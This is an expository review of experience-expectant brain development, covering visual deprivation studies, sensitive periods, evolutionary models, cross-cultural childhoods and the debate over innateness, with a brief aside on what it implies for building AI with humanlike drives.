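# Experience-expectant development and the species-typical environment

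## Expected and individual experience in brain development

Researchers distinguish two ways that experience affects brain development. *Experience-expectant development* relies on input that nearly all members of a species have received throughout its evolution, such as patterned light or the sound of speech. *Experience-dependent development* stores information specific to an individual's life, such as the words of a particular language or the way home from school, and can occur at any age.

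Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987), in *Experience and Brain Development*, proposed the terms "experience-expectant" and "experience-dependent" because they thought the older terms, "critical period" and "sensitive period", were useful labels that explained very little. The biologist Patrick Bateson had likened the traditional idea to a window that opens briefly, with experience shaping development only while it is open. For a kitten's vision, the window might open when the eyes do and close a few weeks later. Greenough and his co-authors preferred to classify by the kind of information a brain stores and how it stores it, since researchers can then ask why such a dependence on experience evolved, what the input has to be like, and how much of it the young animal obtains for itself. Their terms are still in ordinary use, and Fandakova and Hartley (2020), in *Mechanisms of learning and plasticity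 in childhood and adolescence*, define both in much the same way.

Relying on experience to wire a sense is risky, because the sense can stay impaired for life if the right input does not arrive on time. Greenough and colleagues argue that when the input almost always arrives, genes need only specify the wiring roughly, and experience can finish it better than genes alone could. Knudsen (2004), in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, gives the example of the exact distance between an animal's two eyes. Depth perception depends on that distance, which varies from one animal to the next, so the circuits that compute depth calibrate themselves on what the two eyes see.

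### Surplus connections and the two eyes

Greenough and colleagues proposed that expected input shapes the developing brain by influencing which synapses (the connections between nerve cells) survive. The brain first produces more synapses than can survive, largely on an internal schedule. Experience then makes some of them more active than others, and the active ones tend to persist while the rest disappear. The result is hard to undo because the alternative wirings that the lost synapses could have supported are gone too. The word "expectant" is a figure of speech for the surplus and does not imply that the tissue foresees anything. In a simple case outside the brain, each muscle fibre in a newborn rat receives connections from several motor neurons, but two weeks later only one synapse per fibre remains.

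The best-studied case is vision. In the early 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel began sewing one eyelid shut in newborn kittens. A closed lid lets through about a third of the light but no shapes, so the procedure mainly removes patterned vision. In his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, Wiesel (1981) reported that kittens with one eye closed for their first three months were blind in that eye when it reopened. The fault lay in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, where most cells now responded only to the eye that had stayed open. The retina was not at fault. Cells in the relay station between eye and cortex were smaller than normal but still responded briskly, so the fault did not obviously lie there either.

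Two further experiments suggested that the damage was not simply decay from disuse. The review *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that after one eye had been closed, over 98 per cent of the recorded cells failed to respond to it, but after both eyes had been closed from birth, more than half the cells still responded to both. If disuse alone were responsible, closing both eyes should have harmed each at least as much. Hubel and Wiesel also covered the two eyes in alternation, so that each saw normally but never together with the other, and nearly all the cells ended up responding to only one eye. They concluded that inputs from the two eyes compete for the same cortical cells.

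Anatomical evidence supported them. In a normal monkey, signals from the left and right eyes reach the cortex in alternating bands, each about half a millimetre wide. Wiesel injected a radioactive tracer into one eye to make its bands visible. In a monkey with one eye closed from the age of two weeks, that eye's bands had shrunk to narrow strips and the open eye's bands had spread into the space between. Greenough and colleagues relied on a later study by Simon LeVay, Wiesel and Hubel, which found that the two sets of nerve endings overlap at first. Normally both sets retreat equally until they form sharp bands. When one eye sees no patterns, its endings retreat further and the other eye's endings keep more of the shared area.

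This account needs correcting in places. Wiesel could reverse the outcome in monkeys by opening the closed eye and closing the other. The shrunken bands then expanded, which requires growth as well as loss. Knudsen lists both pruning and the growth of new axon branches (axons are the fibres that carry a cell's signals) as mechanisms at work in these early periods. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, go further and argue that the main role of early vision is to build cells that respond to combinations of features, above all cells that match what the two eyes see. Recordings that follow the same cells over time show that many start with input from only the opposite-side eye and then gain input from the same-side eye. Poorly matched cells lose one of their inputs, and better matched ones replace them. In their view, only the later-maturing input from the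 same-side eye appears competitive. In mice, closing the opposite-side eye reduces the cortex's response to that eye by the same amount whether or not the other eye is also closed.

That last finding fits poorly with the kitten result. Much of the newer evidence comes from mice, which have few fibres running from an eye to its own side of the brain, so I would not treat the competition account as refuted for cats and monkeys. But selection from a surplus now looks like only one part of the process. The evidence that these circuits need patterned vision to develop normally is stronger than the evidence for how vision shapes them.

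### Rats in complex and bare cages

It is harder for the brain to produce surplus synapses in advance, in the right place, for information that differs between individuals, because neither the content nor the timing is predictable. Greenough and colleagues proposed that the brain instead forms new synapses in response to the event itself, near the circuits that process it. An early form of selection may then act on these new synapses.

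Their main evidence came from rats in three kinds of housing. Some lived in groups of about a dozen in large cages full of objects, which the experimenters changed and rearranged daily. Others lived in pairs or small groups in ordinary laboratory cages, and the rest lived alone in similar cages. Rats from the complex cages had about 2,000 more synapses per neuron in the upper visual cortex than rats that had lived alone, a difference of 20 to 25 per cent. Rats with companions but no objects usually fell in between, closer to the solitary ones. The broad effect has replicated well. Macmillan's textbook figure *Experience affects brain development* reports that rats in the richer setting developed relatively more cerebral cortex in 14 of 16 repetitions.

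More synapses do not necessarily mean more stored information, because a busy cage also brings exercise, stress and stimulation. Greenough and colleagues described two experiments that narrow down the cause. In one, adult rats with surgically divided hemispheres learned a changing series of mazes with the same eye always covered. Most fibres from a rat's eye cross to the other side of the brain, so the training reached mainly one hemisphere. Neurons there grew more branches than those in the other hemisphere, whereas a hormone circulating in the blood would have affected both. In the other experiment, rats learned to reach into a tube for food with one forepaw, and the extra branching appeared in the forelimb area opposite the trained paw. The hindlimb area showed no such difference.

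Rats kept in small cages inside the complex environment, where they could see it but not explore it, gained little in later maze performance. Complex housing led to growth in the neuronal branches that receive synapses, in adult and middle-aged rats as well as young ones. Nobody had yet counted synapses per neuron in the older rats, so the inference that synapses increased too was reasonable but indirect.

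### Where the categories blur

Greenough and colleagues wrote that their account was simpler than the facts, that the two processes probably overlap, and that the two categories might not cover everything. For example, kittens deprived of vision reach a lower peak of synapses per neuron than normal kittens, which suggests that seeing helps produce the surplus of synapses that was supposed to be arranged in advance. Their evidence also came from a limited number of brain regions. Some later reviews, including *From Sensation to Action*, add a third category, experience-independent plasticity, for wiring guided by genes and spontaneous activity without outside stimulation.

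The paper avoids the word "enriched" because the complex cage was an incomplete imitation of the wild and seemed rich only in comparison with "the humdrum life of the typical laboratory animal". Nearly every wild rat meets obstacles, objects and other rats, so some of the 20 to 25 per cent difference might be damage from the absence of this expected input in the bare cage, and involve no individual memories. The maze and reaching experiments are evidence that such damage doesn't explain the whole difference, but they don't show how much each process contributes.

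Young animals also produce some of their own expected input. Greenough and colleagues suggested that an infant's smiles and noises may draw out speech suited to an infant, and that kicking may signal pleasure or distress as well as give the motor system practice. According to *Psychobiology of plasticity*, bird species that store food have a larger hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, than related species that don't, but the difference develops only in birds that get the chance to store food and find it again. The bird's own behaviour generates this experience, though a cage can prevent it. Input can therefore be close to universal even when the surroundings alone don't supply it.

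### Sensitive and critical periods

The older terms remain useful for describing timing. A *sensitive period* is a stage of life in which an experience shapes a trait more than it does at other stages. A *critical period* is a sensitive period after which the effect of the experience, or of its absence, is largely irreversible. Knudsen illustrates the difference with barn owls, which locate prey by sound. If an experimenter alters a young owl's hearing or vision, the owl's brain develops an abnormal map linking sounds to places. Normal hearing and vision in a rich environment can restore a typical map even after the juvenile period, so the period is sensitive but not critical.

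Eye closure does meet the stricter definition. Monkeys were most vulnerable in their first six weeks, when a few days of closure produced a substantial change. Wiesel still found a strong effect when closure began at ten weeks and a moderate one when it began at a year, but no obvious change in an adult after a year and a half of closure. Switching the closure to the other eye at three or six weeks completely reversed the cells' preference, but switching it at one year had no effect. Recovery could also be partial. One monkey whose eye was closed from day 21 to day 30 seemed blind in that eye at first and slowly regained sight over four years with both eyes open. Even then, acuity in that eye was at most half that of the other, and most of the cortical cells still did not respond to it.

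The start of such a period is less certain than its end. Hubel and Wiesel (1970), in *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, reported that kittens become vulnerable suddenly, near the start of the fourth week. Gorzek and Trachtenberg think the sudden onset is an artefact of measurement. Closing the opposite-side eye in the first week after eye opening also holds back responses to the open eye, so the ratio between the two hardly changes and doesn't reveal the harm. Input can also come too early. In *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, ferrets that received patterned light before the normal age developed abnormal cortical responses.

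These labels do not line up with the distinction between expected and individual experience. A duckling follows and bonds with whichever suitable animal or object is nearby in its first days, and Knudsen counts this imprinting as a critical period. The presence of a parent is expected input, but the parent's identity is individual information, which the duckling stores early and permanently. Timetables also differ between parts of the brain. According to figures in Greenough and colleagues, synaptic density in humans stabilizes within one or two years in the visual cortex but takes 10 to 14 years in the frontal cortex.

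### Four questions for any capacity

Evidence about one sense therefore doesn't settle the matter for another, let alone for affection or conscience. Each capacity needs its own answers to four questions:

1. **Was the input near-universal?** Patterned light was, for any species that sees, and Finnish was not. For human social life this is partly a question about what childhoods contained in the distant past.
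2. **Does its absence impair that capacity in particular?** Deprivation can also do general harm through stress or illness. Rats deprived of vision do badly on certain visual tasks but perform normally on similarly complex tasks in other senses, which points to a specific loss.
3. **Does timing matter?** A few days of eye closure in an infant monkey change its cortex more than a year and a half in an adult.
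4. **Can later input repair the loss?** The answer may be yes, no or partly, and it can change within weeks.

Humanlike innate drives are built-in reactions or reward signals that exist before learning and guide it. An AI with such drives would have some of what an infant starts with, but not the childhood in which those drives normally develop. If a human social or moral capacity depends on expected input, copying the drives alone may not produce that capacity. The answers about timing and repair bear on whether training could supply the missing input, and at what stage.

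## What human childhoods reliably contained

The ancestors of every sighted animal were exposed to patterned light. It is much harder to establish what nearly every human child experienced, because talk, play and affection leave no fossils. Evolutionary models can narrow the possibilities by showing what sort of regularity a developing animal could benefit from, but evidence of which regularities existed has to come from demography, history and anthropology.

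### When outside cues are worth using

Plasticity, the ability to adjust to experience, does not evolve everywhere. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019), in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, give the example of the soapberry bug, a seed-eating insect. In Oklahoma, storms kill the bugs at random, so the ratio of females to males keeps changing, and males guard their mates more closely when they have more rivals. In Florida, where the ratio is stable, males guard their mates equally closely even when experimenters vary the ratio in the laboratory.

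The formal models give a developing organism an inherited starting estimate of its surroundings, called a prior. This estimate involves no thought; for example, animals whose ancestors long lived among predators may grow defences by default. The organism then meets cues, which are observations more likely in one kind of environment than in another. The modeller works out which responses to these cues leave the most descendants. Cues are worth using if the prior is often wrong, if the cues separate the possible environments well, and if conditions last long enough for an adjusted body to be useful.

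*Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* describes a simple model of this kind by Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan. The environment is either safe or dangerous and stays that way throughout development. At each step the organism can either sample another cue or build towards one adult form. Its fitness depends on how well its final form matches the environment. Under the best strategies, the organism samples first and specialises afterwards, which produces a sensitive period early in life.

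A small calculation shows why. Suppose the two environments are equally likely (a prior of 0.5) and each cue is right 80 per cent of the time. A "safe" cue is then four times as likely in a safe place as in a dangerous one, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of safety by four:

- before any cue, the odds are 1 to 1 and confidence in safety is 0.50
- after one safe cue, 4 to 1, or 0.80
- after two, 16 to 1, or 0.94
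- after three, 64 to 1, or 0.985

The first safe cue raises the organism's confidence by 0.30 and the third by about 0.04, though each uses up one step of building time. A danger cue lowers confidence from 0.50 to 0.20 if it arrives first, but only from 0.985 to 0.94 if it follows three safe cues. The sensitive period comes early because the same experience has less effect later.

The number of cues an organism needs also depends on its prior. An organism that starts out 90 per cent confident of safety is still 69 per cent confident after one danger cue, and needs a second before danger seems more likely than safety. Noisy cues prolong the uncertainty. If cues are right only 60 per cent of the time, three agreeing cues give 77 per cent confidence, less than a single good cue gives.

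Some animal evidence fits this account. Zebra finches without an adult tutor stay able to learn song for longer than usual, and continuous white noise delays the specialization of hearing in rat pups. To test the role of priors, biologists trained fruit-fly larvae to associate a fruity odour with something unpleasant. Larvae that had initially been attracted to the odour changed their behaviour more than larvae that had not. But besides limiting cues, deprivation can speed up the pruning of synapses in humans, and Frankenhuis and Walasek treat information gathering as one process among several.

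Sensitivity to experience can peak after infancy. Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021), in *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, dropped the assumption that cues are equally reliable at every age. They simulated identical twins, separated them at different ages, gave them different experiences and measured how far they diverged. When cues became more reliable with age, or first more and then less reliable, twins separated in mid-development could diverge most. Constant or falling reliability favoured an early sensitive period. Social attention is a possible human case, since it reveals little about a baby's later prospects of finding a mate but more about an adolescent's.

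The models give less support to the popular idea that a child treats harsh early conditions as a forecast of a harsh adulthood and matures early in response. In a long-lived species, this strategy helps only if conditions barely change over decades and early cues are very accurate. In the Southeast Asian forests where some macaques live, food supply in infancy hardly predicts food supply later, yet infants that receive less energy early on still grow faster. They may be adjusting to lasting damage to their own bodies, which is more predictable than external conditions. Frankenhuis, Nettle and Dall (2019) argue in *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* that few studies have measured either the reliability of cues or the persistence of conditions in real environments, so such disputes often remain unresolved.

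All the evolutionary models of sensitive periods that Frankenhuis and Walasek know of assume that the environment varies, and none covers input that every member of a species receives. The two cases seem to differ because input that is equally common in safe and dangerous places doesn't change the odds that an animal is in one or the other. The animal can still use such input to build or calibrate a circuit, as the visual system does when it adjusts to the distance between the eyes.

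"Expecting" an experience can mean that development relies on an input and may go wrong without it, or that development is ready for an input that often doesn't come. As an example of the second meaning, many crustaceans grow armour if they detect chemicals released by predators, but a crustacean that never encounters a predator isn't deprived. People debating human childhood often confuse the two meanings.

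### From Hartmann to "good enough" parents

The phrase "average expectable environment" comes from psychoanalysis. Heinz Hartmann used it in *Ego Psychology and the Problem of Adaptation*, an essay he presented in 1937 and published in 1939. An English translation appeared in 1958. Hartmann wanted psychoanalysis to study adaptation as well as inner conflict. According to the International Psychoanalytical Association's dictionary, he proposed innate mental structures with biological roots, which fit together in an average expectable environment. He used the phrase to describe a fit between a child and ordinary surroundings, not to estimate how often children had met any particular condition.

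In 1983 the developmental psychologist Sandra Scarr, writing with Richard Weinberg, called most differences between environments "functionally equivalent". In her 1992 presidential address to the Society for Research in Child Development, she argued that children develop normally across a wide range of ordinary homes, provided their parents are "good enough". She excluded violent or neglectful homes from this range, but thought that within it genes explained most of the differences between children. The idea still has defenders, including Whitehurst (2018), who proposes a "good-enough model" on evolutionary grounds, against the view that children need intensive early attention from nurturing adults.

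Diana Baumrind, who studied parenting styles, replied in 1993 that an average expectable environment is not good enough, because differences between ordinary homes affect how well children turn out. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an input can be sufficient for a capacity the whole species shares without being the best available. For example, nearly all children might learn to talk in any ordinary home, while some homes still produce better readers or kinder adults.

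Scarr's stronger claim, that ordinary homes hardly differ in their effects, relied on studies of adoptive families, which are an unusual sample. Stoolmiller (1999), in *Implications of the Restricted Range of Family Environments for Estimates of Heritability*, calculated from two adoption studies that the range of family environments was restricted by about 67 per cent, which corresponds to the top half of a normal distribution. If the poorer half of homes is missing, a study will understate how much homes matter. This weakens Scarr's case about individual differences, but not her point that a species whose young needed exceptional parents would not have survived long.

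### Safe or harsh childhoods

Frankenhuis and the anthropologist Dorsa Amir have argued that psychologists picture the ordinary range of childhood conditions as too safe and too uniform, because they study mostly Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which hold about 12 per cent of humanity. Frankenhuis and Amir define the expectable environment as the range of conditions that shaped the species' developmental mechanisms. Under this definition, the environment is a distribution with an average and a spread, so the useful question about any experience is how often it occurred.

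Their most striking evidence is child mortality. Surveys of small-scale and mostly recent historical societies suggest that before agriculture more than a quarter of infants died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before puberty. Both figures are below 1 per cent in rich industrialized societies, and worldwide in 2017 they were 2.9 and 4.6 per cent. Disease probably caused 70 to 80 per cent of the early deaths. A survey of eight hunter-gatherer and forager-horticulturalist societies attributed 17 per cent of infant and child deaths to violence, including infanticide. The share ranged from 1.4 to 63.5 per cent across the societies, and the overall figure falls to 5 per cent without the Ache and the Hiwi.

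These numbers matter for evolution because a trait that helps a child survive to maturity affects all of that child's later reproduction. Frankenhuis and Amir therefore expect strong selection for ways of coping with hardship in childhood. During a famine among the Masai, for example, fussier babies received more resources than calm ones and survived at a higher rate.

Frankenhuis and Amir think that threats and food shortages were, on average, more common in past childhoods than they are in industrialized societies. For social contact and opportunities to learn, they claim only that the amount and form varied widely, since cultures differ over what counts as enough. Foragers seem to have gone short of food regularly but seldom suffered deadly famines, which by one estimate became about fifteen times more frequent with farming. Frankenhuis and Amir also report little skeletal evidence of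 chronic physical abuse in prehistory. They add that being able to cope with hardship would not make it harmless, just as the immune system's defences against cancer do not make carcinogens safe.

In *Early Adversity and Critical Periods* (2020), the neuroscientists Charles Nelson and Laurel Gabard-Durnam defined adversity as a violation of the expectable environment. An expected experience may be missing, as when a child lacks adequate care, or arrive in an atypical form, as when a caregiver is abusive. Adversity in this sense is distinct from stress, since a home with little language may be adverse without being stressful, and preparing for an exam may be stressful without being adverse. On their account, harm during a critical period is especially likely to last because molecular "brakes" later stabilize the circuit, whether its wiring is good or bad.

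They state that the brain does not expect domestic violence. Frankenhuis and Amir reply, in effect, that violence was frequent enough to have shaped children's responses to it. Both can be right, because a child's brain may need a caregiver to develop normally and also have a prepared response to danger, without needing danger itself. But their predictions differ. If violence is outside the evolved range, researchers should look for disrupted functioning or for ordinary learning that later experience can reverse. If it is within the range, violence at a particular age might also trigger an organized change that is hard to undo.

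The evidence so far doesn't decide between them. A meta-analysis that Frankenhuis and Amir cite links exposure to threat, but not deprivation, with earlier maturation. Nelson and Gabard-Durnam likewise report that threat seems to bring critical periods forward, while the loss of a sensory input such as vision delays them. Earlier maturation in dangerous conditions fits a prepared response, but accumulated bodily damage could also produce it, as with the macaques.

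Kathryn Humphreys and Virginia Salo, whose 2020 paper Frankenhuis and Amir build on, accept that psychologists should revise their idea of the expected childhood to fit a record of high and variable adversity. They still exclude institutional rearing from it as an evolutionary novelty, and Frankenhuis and Amir agree. All sides therefore treat some form of sustained personal care as expected input, though they disagree about how much care is expected, who gives it, and how gentle it is.

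### Speech, play, caregivers and teaching

Some inputs that Western researchers treat as measures of good care vary widely across societies. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues observed the Tsimane, forager-horticulturalists in Bolivia, and estimated that children under four received less than a minute of one-to-one speech per daylight hour. Estimates from recordings in other small-scale societies are higher. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports that Shipibo-Konibo children in Peru heard an average of 3.9 minutes an hour of speech directed to them, nearly half of it from other children. Earlier studies with roughly similar methods found 3.63 minutes among the Tseltal Maya of Mexico and 3.13 among speakers of Yélî Dnye in Papua New Guinea. Speech around the child varied more, from 16.3 minutes an hour among the Shipibo-Konibo to 35.9 among the Yélî Dnye speakers. Researchers define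 and sample speech differently, so small gaps between these numbers mean little.

Tseltal babies spend most of the day on their mothers' backs and hear little speech directed at them, as Marisa Casillas and other fieldworkers have documented. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* reports a study of 21 of these babies, aged about 5 to 15 months and not yet walking, that tracked where they looked when they heard common nouns. The babies understood many words, so infants evidently don't need much direct speech to start learning vocabulary.

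Hearing little speech early in life may still affect other skills. In *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing*, Tsimane children and adults repeated made-up words less accurately than people elsewhere had in earlier studies. This could be a lasting effect, but the studies differ in many ways, and the researchers interpret the comparison cautiously. Tsimane children learn number words in the same stages as children in the United States, Russia and Japan, but two to six years later.

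Face-to-face play follows a similar pattern. A baby carried on its mother's back gets warmth, movement and a view of its surroundings, but sees little of her face. When Heidi Keller and colleagues compared mothers of three-month-olds in 2004, they found much more body contact among Nso farmers in Cameroon, and more mutual gaze and play with objects among middle-class families in Athens. *Early life stress and development* describes parent–child relationships as repetitive, predictable and "marked by contingent parental responses", whose timing and content depend on what the child has just done. Such responses to hunger and distress may be close to universal. Hunter-gatherer caregivers tend to nurse promptly, even though they expect children to fit in with adult life in other ways. It is much less clear whether long, playful exchanges of looks and sounds are equally widespread, and researchers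 disagree about whether the sensitive, attentive mother of attachment theory is a shared human ideal or a Western one.

The responsive person does not have to be the mother. Among the Efe, foragers in the Ituri forest of central Africa, Edward Tronick, Gilda Morelli and Steve Winn found in the 1980s that other people held and looked after babies from the first days of life, and that by about four months babies spent more than half their time with someone other than the mother. Across nonindustrial societies, siblings, grandmothers and other helpers supply nearly half of child care, but they do not fully replace the mother. In all 28 populations in one survey, children whose mothers died were much more likely to die themselves, and in nineteenth-century Sweden only 1.6 per cent of children survived if their mothers died giving birth to them. The effect shrinks or vanishes once a child is weaned,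 which suggests that a good part of it comes from losing the mother's milk.

Explicit teaching varies most of all. The anthropologist David Lancy argues that deliberate instruction by adults is rare outside schooled societies. Lorna Marshall reported no formal instruction among the !Kung of southern Africa, whose children learned by watching more experienced people. Reviews of hunter-gatherer childhoods describe a mixture of observation, play and participation in work. But teaching is far more widespread than lessons if the definition includes giving a child a tool to practise with or laughing at a bad attempt.

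### Sorting the inputs

| Input | How widespread | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Milk, carrying and protection from at least one older person | Near-universal | Babies who lacked them rarely survived to have descendants |
| Human faces, company and a language in use nearby | Near-universal | Present in every known society |
| Prompt response to hunger and distress | Probably near-universal | Widely reported among foragers, though its form varies |
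| Direct speech, face-to-face play, several regular caregivers | Common but variable | Large measured differences between healthy communities |
| Hunger, violence, the early death of a parent | Common but variable | Mortality records and ethnography |
| Formal lessons, storybooks, adult schedules built around the child | Recent or local | Concentrated in schooled, industrialized societies |
| Near-certain survival to adulthood | Recent or local | A product of modern nutrition, hygiene and medicine |

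The top row has the strongest support because the argument for it needs no fieldwork. Human babies cannot feed or protect themselves, and those who received too little care died, so everyone who became a parent had received enough to survive. But this argument covers only the care needed to keep a child alive, not any particular amount of conversation, play or affection.

For everything above that minimum, researchers depend heavily on living or recently recorded societies, which are poor stand-ins for Pleistocene ones. Many of today's foragers trade with farmers, deal with governments and missionaries, use some modern medicine, and live on land nobody else wanted. Contact could have raised their death rates by bringing new diseases or lowered them by bringing clinics. The samples are small, as the eight-society violence figure shows, and infanticide is usually hidden. A habit shared by every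 living group may be ancient, or each group may have arrived at it separately because babies pose the same problems everywhere.

Ethnography gives better evidence about what development requires than about what childhoods contained in the distant past. If Tseltal babies learn words with little direct speech, then early word learning does not depend on much of it, regardless of how mothers spoke to babies 100,000 years ago. It is harder to show that an input is necessary, because if it is present in every healthy community, there is no natural comparison with children who went without it.

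## Whether expected input can be separated from innate design

Experimenters can raise an animal without some experience and see what it can still do, a comparison that healthy human communities do not offer. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour) in Europe around the time of the Second World War, relied heavily on such deprivation experiments. If a songbird that had never heard its own species sang the normal song the following spring, they called the song innate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), they also expected innate behaviour to be constant in form, typical of the species, and complete without practice.

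In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that raising an animal in isolation removes only the influences the experimenter thought to exclude. A chick raised alone still moves, stands on a floor and sees light, and it has already spent three weeks in an egg. Lehrman drew on work by the Chinese psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, who had watched chick embryos through windows in their shells. Kuo traced pecking back to head movements in the egg and thought, though this was speculative, that the beating heart set off the earliest of them. Even if he was wrong about the heart, raising a chick alone after hatching cannot show that nothing in the egg contributed to its pecking.

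The philosophical paper *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors* makes the same point with a hypothetical chick that learned to peck at red spots through conditioning in the egg. An experimenter who began the deprivation at hatching would see the chick peck as soon as the spots appeared and wrongly conclude that the behaviour was innate. Starting earlier might not help, because if the original pecking was spontaneous, there would be no triggering stimulus to withhold.

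Lehrman's paper put the ethologists on the defensive. *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (Kohn, 2024) describes a meeting between the two camps the following year. T. C. Schneirla, Lehrman's doctoral adviser, held that researchers should explain how behaviour develops instead of sorting it into innate and acquired. In a companion article, Kohn points out that proving a behaviour independent of experience would require removing the animal's ability to experience anything at all. Leonard Carmichael came close in the 1920s, when he kept salamander embryos in chloretone, an anaesthetic that stopped them from moving. After he returned them to fresh water, they soon swam much like undrugged animals. Practice was evidently unnecessary, though the embryos had still developed in water of a certain temperature and chemistry. By 1963 Tinbergen had accepted that a deprivation experiment can show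 only which feature of the environment had no influence.

### Ducklings that need to hear themselves

Domestic mallard ducklings hatched in an incubator have never heard an adult duck. Yet when placed between two loudspeakers, they go to the one playing a mallard mother's call rather than a chicken's. This preference looks innate by the early ethologists' criteria.

The American psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb noticed that duck embryos begin calling inside the egg shortly before they hatch, so even a duckling incubated alone hears its own calls. He opened the eggs, muted the embryos by coating their vocal organs with surgical glue, and kept them where they couldn't hear their siblings. After hatching, these ducklings no longer reliably chose the mallard call over the chicken call.

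Gottlieb (1982), in *Development of species identification in ducklings*, reported that a mallard embryo must hear its "contact-contentment call" at four notes a second if the hatchling is to show the normal preference for a mallard mother's call. The mother calls at nearly the same tempo, while a chicken calls more slowly. The embryo also needs to hear the normal variation in its calls.

The role of the embryo's own peeping would have been hard to predict, because the peeping sounds little like the mother's call and occurs before many isolation experiments begin. The preference for the mother's call is typical of the species and develops without any contact with her, but it still depends on the embryo hearing itself.

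### Lorenz's reply

In *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, Lorenz (1965) answered his critics by applying the word "innate" to information instead of to whole behaviours. He thought an animal adapted to its surroundings must contain information about them, and that researchers could ask where that information came from. A woman's palms grow calluses where work rubs them, but ostriches hatch with calluses already in the places that will take pressure, so the information about where they form must be inherited.

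On this view, an experimenter needs to remove only the experiences that could carry the information in question. Male sticklebacks have red bellies and fight one another. Lorenz allowed that a growing stickleback may need oxygen, food, light, detailed images on its retina and "millions of other conditions" before it can respond to a rival. But none of these could supply the information that a rival is red underneath. Lorenz therefore counted that information as fully innate if a stickleback that had never seen a rival attacked an object with a red underside.

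This means that many of the things an experimenter might forget to remove don't matter. But the experimenter still has to judge which experiences could carry the information, and the ducklings show how easily that judgement can go wrong. The embryo's own peeping contained the tempo of the mother's call. Lorenz could have answered that the embryo's voice is inherited, which is true and would place the origin of the tempo in evolution, but the duckling would still need to hear the sound. Where information came from over evolutionary time is a separate question from what an individual needs in order to develop, and Lorenz's definition answers only the first.

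Lorenz argued more convincingly that learning requires some structure to be in place already. A turkey hen with her first brood attacks anything that moves in the nest unless it makes a chick's call. Deaf hens kill their own chicks, while hearing hens will mother a stuffed animal that plays the call through a loudspeaker. Normally, the call leads the hen to learn the chicks' other features within a few hours, and she then accepts them even when they are silent. Lorenz defined the innate as whatever must exist before learning can happen. Any one episode of learning does require such structure, but the structure may itself have needed experience to develop, as the duckling's did.

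Brigandt, in *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, notes that Lorenz never abandoned his sharp division between innate and learned. In 1965 Lorenz still maintained that biologists knew of dozens of mechanisms that owed their fit to the environment entirely to inherited information. He gave a handful of examples, including the mechanism that lets a starling that has never seen the sun use it as a compass.

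### Inheriting more than genes

Lorenz placed inherited information in the genes. Susan Oyama rejected this in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985). The effect of a stretch of DNA depends on the cell that contains it, the other genes active there, and conditions outside the cell. Oyama concluded that the information guiding development arises as genes, cells and surroundings act on one another, rather than existing in the genome beforehand. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes a narrower point that supports her view. Strictly speaking, genes code only for the order of amino acids in proteins, and other causes also help to produce everything that follows.

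The philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray developed this idea into the parity thesis, which holds that any sense in which genes carry developmental information also applies to some other causes. If carrying information just means predicting an outcome, a region of the Y chromosome carries information about a mammal's sex, and incubation temperature carries information about the sex of many reptiles. A stricter definition might require that natural selection shaped the carrier to produce the outcome. Some animals' nests also meet this requirement, because selection has shaped how parents pile up rotting vegetation to keep their eggs at suitable temperatures.

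Griffiths and Gray claim that the distinction between causes that inform development and causes that merely support it does not neatly match the distinction between genes and everything else. They do not claim that genes and temperature do the same job or matter equally for every trait. Biologists have continued to argue over how far to extend the idea of inheritance. Kim Sterelny proposed criteria for deciding what counts as an inheritance system, and Griesemer, Haber and colleagues, in *Critical Notice*, criticized those criteria while defending a broad view of inheritance.

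In *Settling nature and nurture into an ontogenetic niche* (1987), Meredith West and Andrew King observed that many organisms inherit "parents, peers, and the places they inhabit" along with genes, and they called this non-genetic inheritance the ontogenetic niche. They studied brown-headed cowbirds. Female cowbirds do not sing, but they respond to some male songs with small wing movements, and young males adjust their singing accordingly. A young male therefore relies on growing up among females as well as on his genes. Stotz (2017), in *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction*, distinguishes this idea from the more familiar one that animals alter the environment in which natural selection acts on them. Surroundings that animals construct can also produce new differences between individuals as they develop.

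The concept of the ontogenetic niche explains how a species can pass on expected input without a copy of it in the genome. The concept is less useful for identifying that input. Gravity, oxygen, siblings and parental warmth may all be part of the niche, and only an experiment can establish which of them a particular capacity needs to develop.

### What "innate" means

Another objection is to the word "innate" itself. The philosopher Matteo Mameli and the biologist Patrick Bateson counted 26 proposed definitions and rejected all but eight as unclear, or as true of every trait or of none. The remaining definitions include appearing reliably at a particular stage of life, being typical of the species, being an adaptation, and being insensitive to certain environmental changes during development. A trait can meet some of these definitions and fail others. The duckling's preference, for example,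 appears on schedule and is typical of the species, but it is sensitive to the loss of a sound.

People make mistakes when they establish one of these properties and assume another. In 1919 the psychologist Knight Dunlap complained that a writer had inferred from a "pugnacious instinct" that war would always be necessary. Lorenz came close to the same mistake when he warned that people who think human aggression is learned greatly underestimate its danger. Even if aggression is an adaptation, its danger depends on which conditions strengthen or weaken it, and its evolutionary origin doesn't establish what those conditions are.

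Griffiths thinks the confusion persists because people tend to believe that every species has an inner essence. In surveys about birdsong, he and his colleagues found that people were more likely to call a song innate if it was fixed or typical of the species and, to a lesser degree, if it served a function. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels later found that scientists answered much as laypeople did. But the sample of scientists was fairly small, and participants became more systematic when the researchers showed them how the cases differed and asked for reasons. Griffiths would drop the word "innate" from science. The philosopher Fiona Cowie would keep it, because vague concepts can still lead to good research and she thinks this one has, especially in the study of language. She shows that the word has been useful, though the same research might have gone faster without it.

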